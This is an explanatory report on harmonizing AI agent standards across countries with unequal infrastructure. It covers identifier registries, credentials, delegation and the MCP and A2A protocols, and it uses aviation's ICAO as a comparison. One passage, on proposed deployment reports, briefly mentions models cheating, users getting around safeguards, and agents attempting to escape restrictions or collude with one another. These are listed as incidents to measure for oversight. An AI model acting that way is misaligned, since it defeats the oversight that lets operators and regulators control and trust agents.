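# Harmonizing technical standards for AI agents across countries with unequal infrastructure

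## AI agents, technical standards and the comparison with aviation

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as buying, booking or running code, with little step-by-step supervision. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. Governments, companies and standards bodies are now writing technical standards for how agents identify themselves, exchange messages and behave. Harmonizing these standards means bringing national rules and technical systems close enough to work together. Applying a standard takes capacity (staff, laws, money and technical systems), and some countries have far more of it than others.

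Agents are already common online. In July 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare reported that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700%. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite these figures in an article on the laws, protocols and institutions that agents will need. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes how an agent books a trip. The agent connects to booking sites, weighs prices against what it has learned of the user's tastes and willingness to pay, and buys with stored payment details.

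### One booking, three countries

Suppose a travel company in Nairobi runs an agent for its customers, one of whom will be in Shenzhen next week and wants an outdoor table with a view of the bay. The restaurant takes reservations through an agent that a different company operates in China. To get a table, the Nairobi agent presents an identifier from an Estonian registry, which issues identifiers to agents and keeps the records behind them. The three-country arrangement is invented, but the booking is based on an example in *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a post on the site of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In that example, one company's agent makes a booking in Shenzhen with the help of another company's agent.

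A standard could cover any of three things here: identification, communication or behavior.

Identification concerns who is acting, and for whom. If an agent books a table, the customer never turns up and the deposit fails to clear, the restaurant needs someone to pursue. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for secure sign-in. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he treats this as the unresolved question of agent commerce: how can anyone confirm who or what is on the other end when an agent starts a transaction? One answer is an agent identifier. Alan Chan described a simple form in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which lets a person or program know that they are dealing with an agent. The company running the agent can attach further information, such as whether the agent has met certain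 security standards.

Hadfield and colleagues want the identifier to lead back to a legal person through a third-party registry. They compare it to a license plate, which means little on its own but lets others trace the owner when necessary. Under their proposal, the restaurant could ignore identity, check only that an identifier exists, or query the registry for details such as the limits of the agent's authority. They also point out that an agent, unlike a car, can be cloned, split into versions or merged with another, so a registry would have to track each agent's ancestry as well as its owner.

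A communication standard, or protocol, sets out how the two agents exchange messages. The IETF post lists what a protocol might settle: how an agent discovers another agent and what it can do, how it makes a request, what background information it passes along, and how the customer's credentials reach the restaurant's side without revealing more than the booking requires. According to the post, there is little need to standardize the conversation between customers and their own agents, since each product handles that in its own way. Standards are needed when an agent from one organization interacts with an agent or tool from another.

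Behavior covers what the agent may do and how to test that it stays within those limits. This includes whether it must get the customer's consent before paying a deposit, and whether it may book five restaurants and cancel four on the day. Strict and lenient rules both have drawbacks. The IETF post suggests that a human should confirm any payment, but it also raises the possibility that standard confirmations would cause "prompt fatigue", in which people approve everything without reading it.

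Doing well on one of the three does not guarantee doing well on the others. The Nairobi agent could carry a valid identifier, exchange messages without error and still book four tables too many. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, describes a Google protocol in which an agent publishes a card with its name and skills. No third party vouches for what the card claims about the agent's conduct, so a dishonest operator can write whatever it likes. The survey also notes that the same prompt can produce materially different actions on successive runs, which means that behavior cannot reliably identify an agent. This variation is just as much a problem for testing, because an agent that passes once may fail the next time.

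The split also affects who can do the work. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish between changing an agent directly, for instance by training it to follow instructions, and building protocols and systems outside it. They consider the direct approach useful but insufficient. Much of the work on identification and communication happens outside the agent, so a country can take part without building any AI of its own. Behavior depends heavily on the companies that train and run the agents, and most countries host few of them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, is nonetheless addressing identity and behavior together. Davison (2026), in *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity*, reports that it launched a group in July 2026 to work on trusted digital identity and on keeping agents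 accountable throughout their lifecycle. The ITU describes identity alone as insufficient because others must also decide whether, and under what conditions, to trust an agent to act.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The usual vocabulary for standards comes from trade law. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a standard as a document, approved by a recognized body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" but is not mandatory. If compliance is mandatory, the document is a technical regulation. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, warns in its *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) that people often confuse the two terms. The Agreement covers goods but not services, so its duties may not apply to an agent that a company offers online,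 but the distinction between standards and technical regulations is still useful for agents.

Governments can make a voluntary standard binding by law, and trade law pushes them in that direction. When a WTO member needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges the member to use the standard as a basis, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate. A regulation that follows the international standard and pursues a listed aim, such as safety, is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The European Union uses a softer method. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards*, the Commission requests a standard from one of three recognized European bodies, and companies can then use it to show that they comply with EU law. Companies that don't use the standard have to prove compliance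 another way, which is often reason enough to adopt it.

Governments can use procurement to spread a standard without passing a general law. If a ministry buys travel services only from companies whose agents carry a registered identifier, every company that wants the contract will register its agents. The WTO agreement's duty to build on international standards does not apply to government purchasing specifications, which the agreement expressly leaves to a separate treaty on procurement.

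Market practice may matter most for agents, at least early on. Chan gives the example of a bank that requires any agent using its services to have a digital signature that uniquely identifies it. An agent without the signature cannot reach the account, even though no legislature has acted. Hadfield and colleagues say their proposed registry could start with industry adoption and needs no new legislation or government body. They expect public reports on how deployed models behave to spread in a similar way. Once one developer publishes, others will come under pressure to follow, and a legislature might later make the reports compulsory.

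In a country with little infrastructure, companies can adopt a standard before their government has the staff to regulate anything. But foreign banks and booking services can also impose a standard on those companies without consulting their government. If the banks recognize only certain registries, a company in Nairobi may have to register abroad or lose the business. Chan worries about a version of this, in which valuable services accept only agents from approved companies and users end up tied to agents that serve them badly.

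### Harmonized and identical rules

Rules can be harmonized without being identical. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1976) counted standards from different bodies as harmonized if they covered the same scope and were either technically identical or "recognized as technically equivalent in practice". (The EU uses "harmonised standard" more narrowly, as a legal label for standards that the Commission has requested.) The WTO agreement similarly requires members to give positive consideration to accepting another member's differing regulations as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that those regulations fulfil the objectives of their own.

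How much standards can differ between countries depends on what they cover. Protocols need near-identical rules for the messages agents exchange, because two agents that format a date or a payment confirmation differently will fail to complete a booking unless someone builds a translator between them. Registries can differ more. Estonia and Kenya might keep their records under different laws, as long as each can read and check the other's identifiers. Rules on agents' behavior can differ even more. One country might require a customer's consent to every payment while another allows an agent to spend freely up to a low limit, and each might reasonably decide that the other's rule protects customers well enough.

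But equivalence is also demanding, because somebody has to judge whether the foreign rule achieves its aim and whether the foreign testing is competent. The WTO agreement recognizes that governments may need prior consultations on these questions, and its preamble acknowledges that developing countries may have special difficulties in formulating and applying regulations, standards and testing procedures. Trade law has also accepted for decades that weak infrastructure can justify an exception. Under the agreement, governments should base their testing procedures on international guides where these exist, but they may depart from a guide that is inappropriate for them because of, among other reasons, "fundamental technological or infrastructural problems", provided they explain why on request.

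### Why states join protocols and relax behavior rules

How much damage an exception does depends partly on why a state wants it. Abbott and Snidal's *International "Standards" and International Governance* distinguishes standards that address a coordination problem from standards that address a prisoners' dilemma. In a coordination problem, each party does best by doing what the others do. Protocols are a typical example because they become more valuable to each user as more people adopt them. In a prisoners' dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Pollution limits often have this form. A state that exempts its factories saves the whole cost of the filters but bears only part of the harm.

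An example with two states, A and B, and invented numbers shows the difference. A state loses 1 by joining a protocol and gains 4 in return, but only if the other state joins too. A state loses 3 by enforcing a behavior rule, such as compulsory testing of agents before release, and each state, including the one enforcing the rule, gains 2 because both suffer less from badly behaved agents.

| What the states do | Protocol: net gain to A, B | Behavior rule: net gain to A, B |
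|---|---|---|
| Both take part | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Only A takes part | −1, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Neither takes part | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Once both states use the protocol, neither has a reason to leave, because leaving would reduce its gain from 3 to 0. The protocol is hard to start, however, because the first state to adopt it pays for equipment that connects it to nobody. The behavior rule is hard to maintain. If both states enforce it, B can raise its gain from 1 to 2 by relaxing enforcement, and A then does better to relax as well. More generally, suppose that enforcement costs each state *c* and brings a benefit of *b* to every state, including the one that pays. Each state saves *c* − *b* by relaxing whenever *c* is larger than *b*, but all *n* states together are better off enforcing as long as *nb* is larger than *c*. With nearly two hundred states, a rule can be well worth having for the world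 even when each government would gain by relaxing its own enforcement.

States that agree on the need for one protocol may still fight over whose to use, since the winner's companies avoid the cost of switching. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a US government program that aims both to prevent a fragmented ecosystem and to secure American leadership in international standards bodies. A poor state with few online transactions may stay out of a protocol simply because joining would cost more than it brings in. Conversely, a government may willingly enforce an expensive behavior rule because it protects the country's own citizens, or because richer markets turn away agents that have not passed the test.

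Every state gains from being able to read the same agent identifiers, but issuing them carefully takes work. An Estonian registry, for example, has to check whom an agent acts for, keep its records current and answer requests from a restaurant in Shenzhen that pays it nothing. A registry that skipped those checks could sell identifiers cheaply to anyone, and most of the harm would fall on people in other countries.

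A state that declares an exception from a protocol mostly isolates itself, so other states have little reason to suspect its motives. An exception from a behavior rule or from the duties of a registry is harder to interpret, because the declaration looks much the same whether the state lacks the money and staff to comply or has found a way to undercut its neighbors.

### The International Civil Aviation Organization

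Civil aviation has faced this problem for some eighty years. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international standards for civil flight, has 193 member states, nearly all the states in the world. Its founding treaty is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, known as the Chicago Convention, which states signed in Chicago on 7 December 1944. The treaty recognizes each state's complete sovereignty over its own airspace and commits members to work together to make their rules as uniform as is practicable. ICAO's technical rules are called Standards and Recommended Practices. According to ICAO's news platform, Uniting Aviation, states draw on them when writing their own legally enforceable regulations. An ICAO Standard places a stronger obligation on states than a standard does in trade law, because a state that departs from one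 must notify ICAO.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has to write rules that work both for states with large aviation authorities and modern radar and for states with a handful of inspectors. It cannot easily write separate rules for rich and poor states, because aircraft fly between them every day. One of its strategic goals, "No Country Left Behind", includes support for states that need help with capacity and implementation.

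An airliner may be registered in one country, fly for an airline in a second and take instructions from a controller in a third, much as the Nairobi agent operates in Shenzhen under an Estonian identifier. The controller needs to know which aircraft is calling, both sides need a common way to talk, and everyone nearby depends on the crew and the airline having met rules that another government enforced. Aviation also began with advantages that agent standards lack, including a treaty that nearly every state has joined and a strong shared interest in preventing collisions. If unequal states have failed to follow common rules even in aviation, the prospects for agents are poor. Where they have succeeded, the methods ICAO and its members used are worth studying in detail, though some may not suit software because of how it differs from aircraft.

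## The agent standards being written and how they work

Designs for agent identifiers differ most over who keeps the records and who can cancel an identity. Hadfield and colleagues based their proposal on an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) describes a much more detailed scheme. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF. China has published a national standard and begun to issue codes.

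### Three designs for agent identifiers

China's standard, GB/Z 185-2026, has seven parts: general architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent description, agent discovery, interaction between agents, and the use of outside tools. The China Electronics Standardization Institute organized more than 70 companies to write it, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026). The GB/Z prefix marks a guiding technical document, which companies are free to ignore, while GB marks a mandatory national standard and GB/T a voluntary one.

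That freedom may not last for identity codes. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from an office that follows Chinese standards for European industry, reports that the Standardization Administration of China plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilot users have tested them. Every agent operating in China might then need an identifier that follows the Chinese format. Some pilots are already under way. 马, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, an article from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a group of 27 organizations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, that took on this role in December 2025. (The article counts eight documents in the series, where the ministry and SESEC count seven.)

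*给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (卢, 2026) carries a report by the state broadcaster, CCTV, that organizers issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries at a first ceremony in Beijing in July 2026. This is the best figure for the number of codes, though it does not come from a standards body. According to the same report, an English translation of the standard is already public, Russian and Arabic versions will follow, and China intends to promote the standard abroad, starting with regions such as Southeast Asia.

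Drake's draft has no official standing because the IETF has not adopted it, and it expires on 30 April 2027 unless Drake renews it. Drake runs 1id.com, the only registration service the draft lists as working, and describes its software as beta. The procedure for enrolling an agent at the highest level of assurance exists only as a proof of concept, which Drake has measured on four security chips.

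| | Pairwise identifiers (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu) | Tiered registry (Drake) | Chinese identity codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the records | Third-party registries | One global registry, fed by competing registrars | Identity registration service providers |
| What the identifier leads to | A responsible legal person | The same agent over time; a human operator is optional | A single agent that the provider has verified |
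| When other parties check it | When they choose to | When they choose to | Before any interaction |
| Who can cancel it | Not specified | Only the holder of the agent's key | The registration service provider |

### Registration

Suppose the Nairobi travel company wants an identifier for its booking agent. Under the proposal from Hadfield and colleagues, the registry that links the agent to a legal person would also store an "agent profile". The standard fields would list the AI models inside the agent, the evaluations it has been through, the company that provides it, its principal, what it may do and who approved that. Other fields would depend on the setting, such as a short description of the agent's goal.

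In China, the registration service provider verifies the agent, opens an account for it, allocates a code and issues credentials. The codes are hierarchical, and each belongs to only one agent.

Drake focuses more on whether an agent is the same one as last time, and whether one operator is posing as thousands of agents, than on who owns the agent. The global record may not contain the operator's contact details, although the company that enrolls the agent may keep them. Because software can generate a million identities at almost no cost, Drake defines five tiers of assurance and ties the more trusted identities to physical hardware. The "sovereign" tier relies on a security chip of the kind built into most modern computers, and the "portable" tier on a smart card or security key. In both, one device can support only one identity. The "enclave" and "virtual" tiers use keys that a device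 or cloud provider protects, but an operator may be able to create many of them. The "declared" tier requires only a software key. A bank might accept only the top two tiers, while a restaurant might accept any of them.

Enrollment in the sovereign tier takes several steps:

1. A registrar, meaning a company accredited to enroll agents, checks the manufacturer's certificate for the chip's built-in key against a list of accepted manufacturers.
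2. The registrar has the chip create a new signing key in response to a random challenge. A correct response proves that the new key and the built-in key are in the same chip.
3. The registrar computes a fingerprint of the built-in key, and the global registry checks that no other identity has claimed that fingerprint.
4. The registry assigns a permanent identifier.

The identifier is 20 random consonants drawn from an alphabet of 19, which gives 19²⁰, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, possible values before the registry filters out conspicuous patterns. It contains no vowels or digits, so nobody can register identities in bulk in the hope of drawing a word or a lucky number to sell.

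Drake wants a single registry for the whole world to enforce the one-device rule, because the same chip could obtain an identity from each of two independent registries. The version of the draft that Drake published in May 2026 allowed several registries and let any organization with an internet domain issue identifiers in its own namespace. The October version drops both options. The Estonian body in the booking example would therefore be a registrar, enrolling agents into a database that another organization runs. Drake accepts that people may prefer a registrar in their own jurisdiction, and that a single registry concentrates risk. The draft's remedy is to keep encrypted copies of the records so that a successor can take over. But the body that would supervise the system does not exist yet, and governments could not run their own national registries within it.

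### Credentials and how others check them

An identifier proves little by itself, because anyone can copy it. The agent also needs a credential, a statement that the registrar signs with a secret key and that others can check with the matching public key. In Drake's scheme, the credential is a small file, or token, that lists the registrar, the agent, the service the token is meant for, the tier and the expiry time, which Drake suggests setting about five minutes after issue. The token also contains the agent's public key, which lets a restaurant confirm that whoever presents the token is entitled to it.

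To book a table, the agent sends its token with the request and signs the web address, the token and the content of the request. Someone who intercepted the message could not change a table for two into a table for twenty without invalidating the signature. They also could not resend the message later, because each request carries a timestamp and a random number that the restaurant should accept only once.

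The restaurant's software then looks up the agent in the global registry to find which registrar currently serves it. It confirms that this registrar issued the token, then fetches the registrar's public key to check the signature on the token. Finally, it checks the agent's signature on the request. The initial lookup prevents one registrar from issuing tokens for another registrar's agents.

This depends on an honest registrar. Drake acknowledges that a corrupt one could label cheap software keys as hardware, and that the registry could not detect invented fingerprints by checking for duplicates. The draft relies on accreditation and audits to catch such fraud. Malicious software on the agent's computer could also use the genuine key to sign requests, and the restaurant would see nothing wrong.

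How much checking to require is a policy choice. Hadfield and colleagues let the other party decide, so an agent moving a large sum might have to prove its authority or reveal its principal. The Chinese standard requires agents to authenticate each other before they interact. If the Shenzhen restaurant follows that standard, its agent needs a way to read the Nairobi agent's Estonian identifier before they can discuss a reservation. The ministry's account of the standard does not mention recognition of foreign identifiers, so the travel company may need a Chinese code as well.

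### Delegation to a subagent

Agents often split their work among subagents. The Nairobi agent might create one to search for restaurants, another to compare menus and a third to make the booking, and each might exist for a few seconds. It is not obvious which of them needs an identifier. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes a discussion of this question at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. She writes that existing standards have often blurred the distinction between a piece of software and one running copy of it. She also separates identity from authority. Knowing which software sent a request reveals little about whether the request is permitted, and a service can confirm that an agent has permission without learning who granted it.

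A delegation chain is one way to pass on that permission. Suppose the customer signs a statement that lets the Nairobi agent book one table and pay a deposit of up to $50. The agent signs a narrower statement that lets a subagent ask about tables but not pay. The subagent presents both statements to the restaurant, which checks the two signatures and confirms that the second permission falls within the first. If the subagent tries to pay, the restaurant can see that it isn't authorized to. In another Internet-Draft, Singla builds an entire identity system on such chains, without a central identity provider.

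OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, already has some of the parts needed for an agent to act on a person's behalf. It lets a person give one service limited access to another without sharing a password. A 2020 extension allows a token to name both the person who gave authority and the software using it, and to list earlier links in the chain of delegation. A restaurant that receives a booking from an agent still has to trust whoever signed the first link and understand the permissions the same way the customer does. A valid signature doesn't show whether permission to book "one table" also covers holding a second in reserve.

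None of the three identifier designs fully specifies how to handle subagents. Hadfield and colleagues want their record of an agent's ancestry to cover agents that last anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years, but they do not specify how. Drake's scheme assigns identities to independently accountable actors rather than to every running copy, so a subagent does not need its own security chip, but the draft leaves permissions to other standards. The ministry says each agent receives one of the Chinese codes but does not explain whether a subagent counts as an agent.

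### Revocation

In a UN transcript, a speaker lists verifiable identity, traceable delegation and "effective revocation" among the things agents need to work across jurisdictions. The designs differ on who should have the power to revoke. China's standard provides for suspending, reactivating and revoking an agent's identity. If the Nairobi agent had a Chinese code and took deposits without booking tables, its provider could shut it out of every service that checks the codes. A government could use the same power against a foreign competitor that had done nothing wrong.

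Drake does not let anyone revoke an agent's identity. Only someone with the agent's key can retire it, and even then the record remains. The restaurant can still refuse to deal with the agent, and anyone can attach a bad reputation to the permanent identifier. The governing body can strip a dishonest registrar of its accreditation, but this cuts off all the agents that the registrar serves, including honest ones, until they move to another. If an agent's only chip fails and there is no backup device, its owner permanently loses control of the identity. Drake allows no recovery because a thief could pretend to have lost a chip and claim the identity with a new one.

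Withdrawing an agent's permission is often enough, without revoking its identity. A customer who has changed her mind about Shenzhen can cancel the agent's authority to pay, while its identifier stays valid so that the restaurant can pursue an unpaid bill. However, the cancellation has to reach the restaurant. Short-lived credentials reduce the delay because they soon expire, but the agent must contact its registrar every few minutes to renew them. An outage at the registrar would then stop the agent almost as quickly as a revocation would.

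### The privacy objection

An identifier that makes an agent accountable can also expose the person behind it. Flanagan points out that an agent's requests may reveal more than web browsing does. A tracking company might learn from a browser that someone looked at several airlines, but it might learn from an agent that she wants a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let separate services link such requests to one another and to one person. Even if the identifier names only the software, the details that agents exchange to establish trust could identify the user.

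Hadfield and colleagues propose a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", which links an agent to a legal person without revealing that person to a service such as a restaurant. In digital identity, "pairwise" normally means that each service sees a different identifier, so a restaurant and an airline cannot use the identifiers to match their records. A registry could place the link between the identifier and the person in escrow with a neutral third party, who would disclose it only through due process of law after the agent had caused harm.

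This reply answers much, but not all, of the objection. Different codes offer little protection if the agent gives the restaurant and the airline the same phone number and card details. Someone still holds the record linking the codes to the real person, and a breach could expose it. The agent profile can also defeat the pseudonym, because it includes the principal's identity. Hadfield and colleagues would let agents decide who may query the profile, but an agent has little choice when a bank refuses to serve it without access. They also do not settle whose law governs disclosure across borders. A restaurant in Shenzhen might ask an Estonian registry to name a Kenyan customer, and the three countries could have different standards of due process.

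Drake makes the opposite trade-off, deliberately making the permanent identifier easy to track across services because an agent could otherwise shed a bad reputation. The draft keeps operators' details out of the public record and lets other standards offer proofs that hide the identifier, such as proofs that confirm only the agent's tier. But every service that receives the ordinary token sees the same identifier.

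### The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Two protocols dominate discussion of how agents communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to outside tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another. A single booking could use both protocols.

Suppose the restaurant offers a simple tool for checking free tables. Through MCP, the Nairobi agent first asks the restaurant's server for a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the exact inputs it accepts. The AI model reads the descriptions and chooses a tool, and the application sends a request. In simplified form, the request looks like this:

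```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_table",
    "arguments": {
      "date": "2026-12-10",
      "time": "19:30",
      "guests": 2,
      "seating": "outdoor"
    }
  }
}
```

The server's reply carries the same number, 7, so that the application can match it to the request, and contains either a list of tables or an error. MCP fixes the outer form of the message and the method name "tools/call". Each restaurant chooses its tool's name and inputs, so another restaurant might call the same tool "check_availability" and ask for the time in a different format. A programmer would have to adapt older software to each restaurant, but an AI model can usually work out the difference from the tool's description, which helps explain why a standard that specifies so little is useful.

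A2A suits a case where the restaurant has its own agent that can negotiate. That agent publishes a card listing its name, its skills, the address for messages and the accepted ways of signing in. *AI Identity* criticizes these cards because no outside party vouches for them. The Nairobi agent sends a message asking for an outdoor table for two at 7:30. The restaurant's agent opens a numbered task and marks it as needing input, because outdoor tables are free only from 8:15. The Nairobi agent accepts the later time under the same task number, and the restaurant's agent marks the task as completed and attaches a confirmation. A2A standardizes the card, the messages and the stages of the task. It does not require either company to reveal which model it uses or how its agent reached a decision.

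Both protocols leave the terms of the deal to the parties. Neither defines a refundable deposit or specifies whether an agent may hold several tables at once. They rely on other standards, such as OAuth, for identity and permission.

American companies created both MCP and A2A. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and gave it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the Linux Foundation. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. The Linux Foundation is a US nonprofit that hosts open-source projects for many competing companies. Anyone can read the specifications and propose changes, but governments have no vote, and most of the protocols' maintainers come from technology companies.

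China has chosen to write its own agent standards. The sixth part of GB/Z 185-2026 covers how agents interact in pairs, in groups or in a mixture of the two, and the seventh covers how they call outside tools. Together they overlap heavily with A2A and MCP. The ministry mentions both protocols but argues that no international consensus has formed around them and that they do not fully meet the industry's needs. SESEC thinks China will very likely develop its protocols at home and then propose them to ISO, the ITU and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical and electronic standards.

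The Shenzhen booking would still be possible with two families of protocols. The travel company could support both, or pay for a translation service, which somebody would have to update whenever either side changed its rules.

### Management systems and tests of conduct

The best-known international standard for AI behavior, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), applies to organizations that develop or use AI, not to the AI itself. It is a management-system standard, like the ISO standards for quality control and information security. An organization that follows it sets a policy for AI, decides who is responsible for what, assesses risks and effects on people, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

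Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue certificates after their auditors have read the organization's documents, interviewed staff and looked for evidence that it follows its own procedures. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for these bodies, including what their auditors need to know about AI. It makes certificates from different auditors more comparable without changing what they certify.

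The travel company could earn a certificate even though its agent sometimes books four tables too many. The auditor would check that the company had considered the risk, assigned someone to watch for it and acted on complaints, but would not normally run the agent through a thousand bookings and count the mistakes. A certificate may cover only part of a company, and it remains valid when the company replaces the agent's underlying model, if the change follows the right procedure. Good management probably makes bad conduct less likely, but a restaurant that wants to know how this agent behaves needs other evidence.

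A test of conduct would put the agent in realistic situations many times, because the same instructions can lead to different actions. Suppose an agent overbooks on one run in 200, and each run is independent. The chance of seeing no fault in 100 test runs is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. A tester would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once. The result would apply only to that version of the agent, in situations like those in the test, so the tests would have to be repeated when the model changed. Measuring an uncommon fault takes far more work than checking whether a company has a complaints procedure, which an inspector can do in an afternoon.

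Hadfield and colleagues suggest gathering evidence after release as well. Their "model deployment cards" would be regular reports, perhaps quarterly, on how a company's models behave in use. The public part might include how often users misuse a model or get around its safeguards, and how often the model cheats. The reports would also cover the company's internal use, including attempts by agents to escape their restrictions or collude with one another, and some of these figures might go only to auditors or regulators. Developers already hold most of the data, so the reports need not cost much. But each company would be reporting on itself, and nobody could compare the figures if companies counted incidents differently, so a standard for counting them would have to come first.

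According to SESEC, China's Standardization Administration also plans to bring forward standards for auditing agents and for trading between agents, but has not made clear whether companies will have to follow the standards.

### Progress at the IETF, NIST and the ITU

The IETF's work is the most technical and scattered. At IETF 127, two established working groups, OAuth and WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), held a joint session on identity. OAuth deals with permission to use a service, and WIMSE deals with how running programs identify themselves when they work across several systems. A separate session called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) discussed how to trace what agents do on other people's behalf. AUDIT was a "Birds of a Feather" session, where IETF participants usually discuss whether a problem deserves a working group.

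Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, describes two further IETF groups with narrower tasks. Web Bot Auth is developing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites. AI Preferences is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but it does not try to enforce those preferences or monitor compliance. Flanagan thinks the groups overlap less than their names suggest.

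Work on communication between agents began informally at the IETF. According to the IETF post cited for the Shenzhen example, about 125 people attended a side meeting on the subject in Montreal in person, and roughly as many joined online. The organizers planned to draft a charter for a working group and to involve the creators of existing protocols. They argue that a standard from an open body is usually adopted more widely than one from a single company.

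So far, the US government has mostly sought input for agent standards. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to support industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and to fund or conduct research on agent security and identity. It asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about agent identity and authorization by 2 April. It also planned listening sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular industries. NIST promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead" but set no date for a finished standard.

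The ITU's group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents (FG-TIDA) has the broadest remit and has only just begun work. According to Compare the Cloud's *UN standards body opens a working group*, it plans to produce common terminology, reference designs for identity and agent discovery, and ways to make digital credentials work together. The ITU also wants a roadmap to coordinate the other organizations in the field. The group's co-chairs come from the French technology company Thales and from Cognizant in the United Kingdom, and its vice-chairs from Huawei in China and Knostic in the United States. Any interested expert may join, in person or online.

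The group scheduled its first meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. Shortly before the meeting, the ITU still listed the group's working groups as "coming soon". No results from the meeting had appeared by 5 December. The ITU has set the second meeting for 26 and 27 January 2027 in Geneva. The group's reports and specifications will not be ITU Recommendations, the organization's formal standards, but the ITU encourages the group to write them in the same style so that they are easier to convert later. The ITU's members would decide whether to convert them.

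## What a state needs to apply an agent standard

Even if the ITU finished a Recommendation, each government would still have to rely on its existing registers, networks and inspectors to apply it. The three kinds of agent standard rely on different national systems.

| Kind of standard | National systems it relies on | What they do in the Shenzhen booking |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Company register, digital identity for people, trusted certificate issuers | Confirm that the travel company exists, who its customer is and that the agent's credential is genuine |
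| Communication | Reliable connectivity, services with machine-readable interfaces | Carry the request and let the restaurant's software answer it |
| Behavior | Testing laboratories, accreditation bodies, incident reporting, regulators with technical staff | Measure how often the agent overbooks, collect complaints and act on them |

### Registers, digital identity and certificates

A registry that links an agent to a legal person has to find that person in an official record. For a company, this is usually the national company register, which shows whether the business exists and who may sign for it. If the company register is out of date, the agent registry may issue a valid identifier to a company that has closed.

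For an individual, the registry needs a digital identity that works without a visit to an office. *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*, which the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer presented at the ITU in March 2026, gives the latest figures. In 2025, 89 countries had digital identity systems for remote transactions, up from 81 in 2021, but more than 2.8 billion people, including 1.8 billion adults, had no access to one. The World Bank's *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset*, which defines the measure as a government-recognized digital identity for secure online transactions, put the number without access at 3.3 billion or more in 2021. The gap is widest in low-income countries and sub-Saharan Africa. All these figures are estimates. The dataset combines surveys with official sources because there is no single recognized measure of what national identity systems can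 do digitally.

The share of people who own a digital ID is also a poor measure of how many use it. Eichholtzer reports that 70% of people in Vietnam own one but under 20% have used it. In Turkey, 86% of adults own the national digital ID and 53% have used it to confirm their identity online.

A certificate issuer confirms who holds the keys used to make digital signatures. A government can set one up with a secure site and a few specialists, but the issuer is useful abroad only if foreign software accepts its certificates. For example, a restaurant's software in Shenzhen could reject Kenyan agents even if Kenya ran its issuer without error.

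The design of a standard affects how much infrastructure a country needs to apply it. Drake's tokens last five minutes, so an agent must contact its registrar every few minutes. Eichholtzer recommends credentials that others can check without a live connection to a central server, and the World Bank supports an offline national ID in Benin that uses QR codes. However, a business that checks a credential offline will not know if the issuer recently canceled it.

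### Connectivity and services that agents can use

In *Facts and Figures 2026*, the ITU (2026) estimates that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. 5G networks cover 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. In the least developed countries, a mobile data plan typically costs 6.1% of national income per person, about three times the usual affordability target of 2%. According to CADE's *ITU report says global connectivity is improving, but gaps remain*, low-income economies averaged 42 out of 100 in 2026 on the ITU's connectivity index, which combines ten indicators, while high-income economies averaged 93.

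These gaps probably make an agent protocol look harder to use than it is. The request for an outdoor table in the previous section is less than a kilobyte. Suppose a complete booking, with all its signatures and replies, takes 100 kilobytes. The average mobile broadband subscription in a low-income country carries 3.4 gigabytes a month, enough for about 34,000 bookings. The agent usually runs in a data center, so the customer's phone only has to send instructions and receive the result. Outages are a bigger problem than slow connections, because a hotel that loses power every evening cannot answer requests while the power is out.

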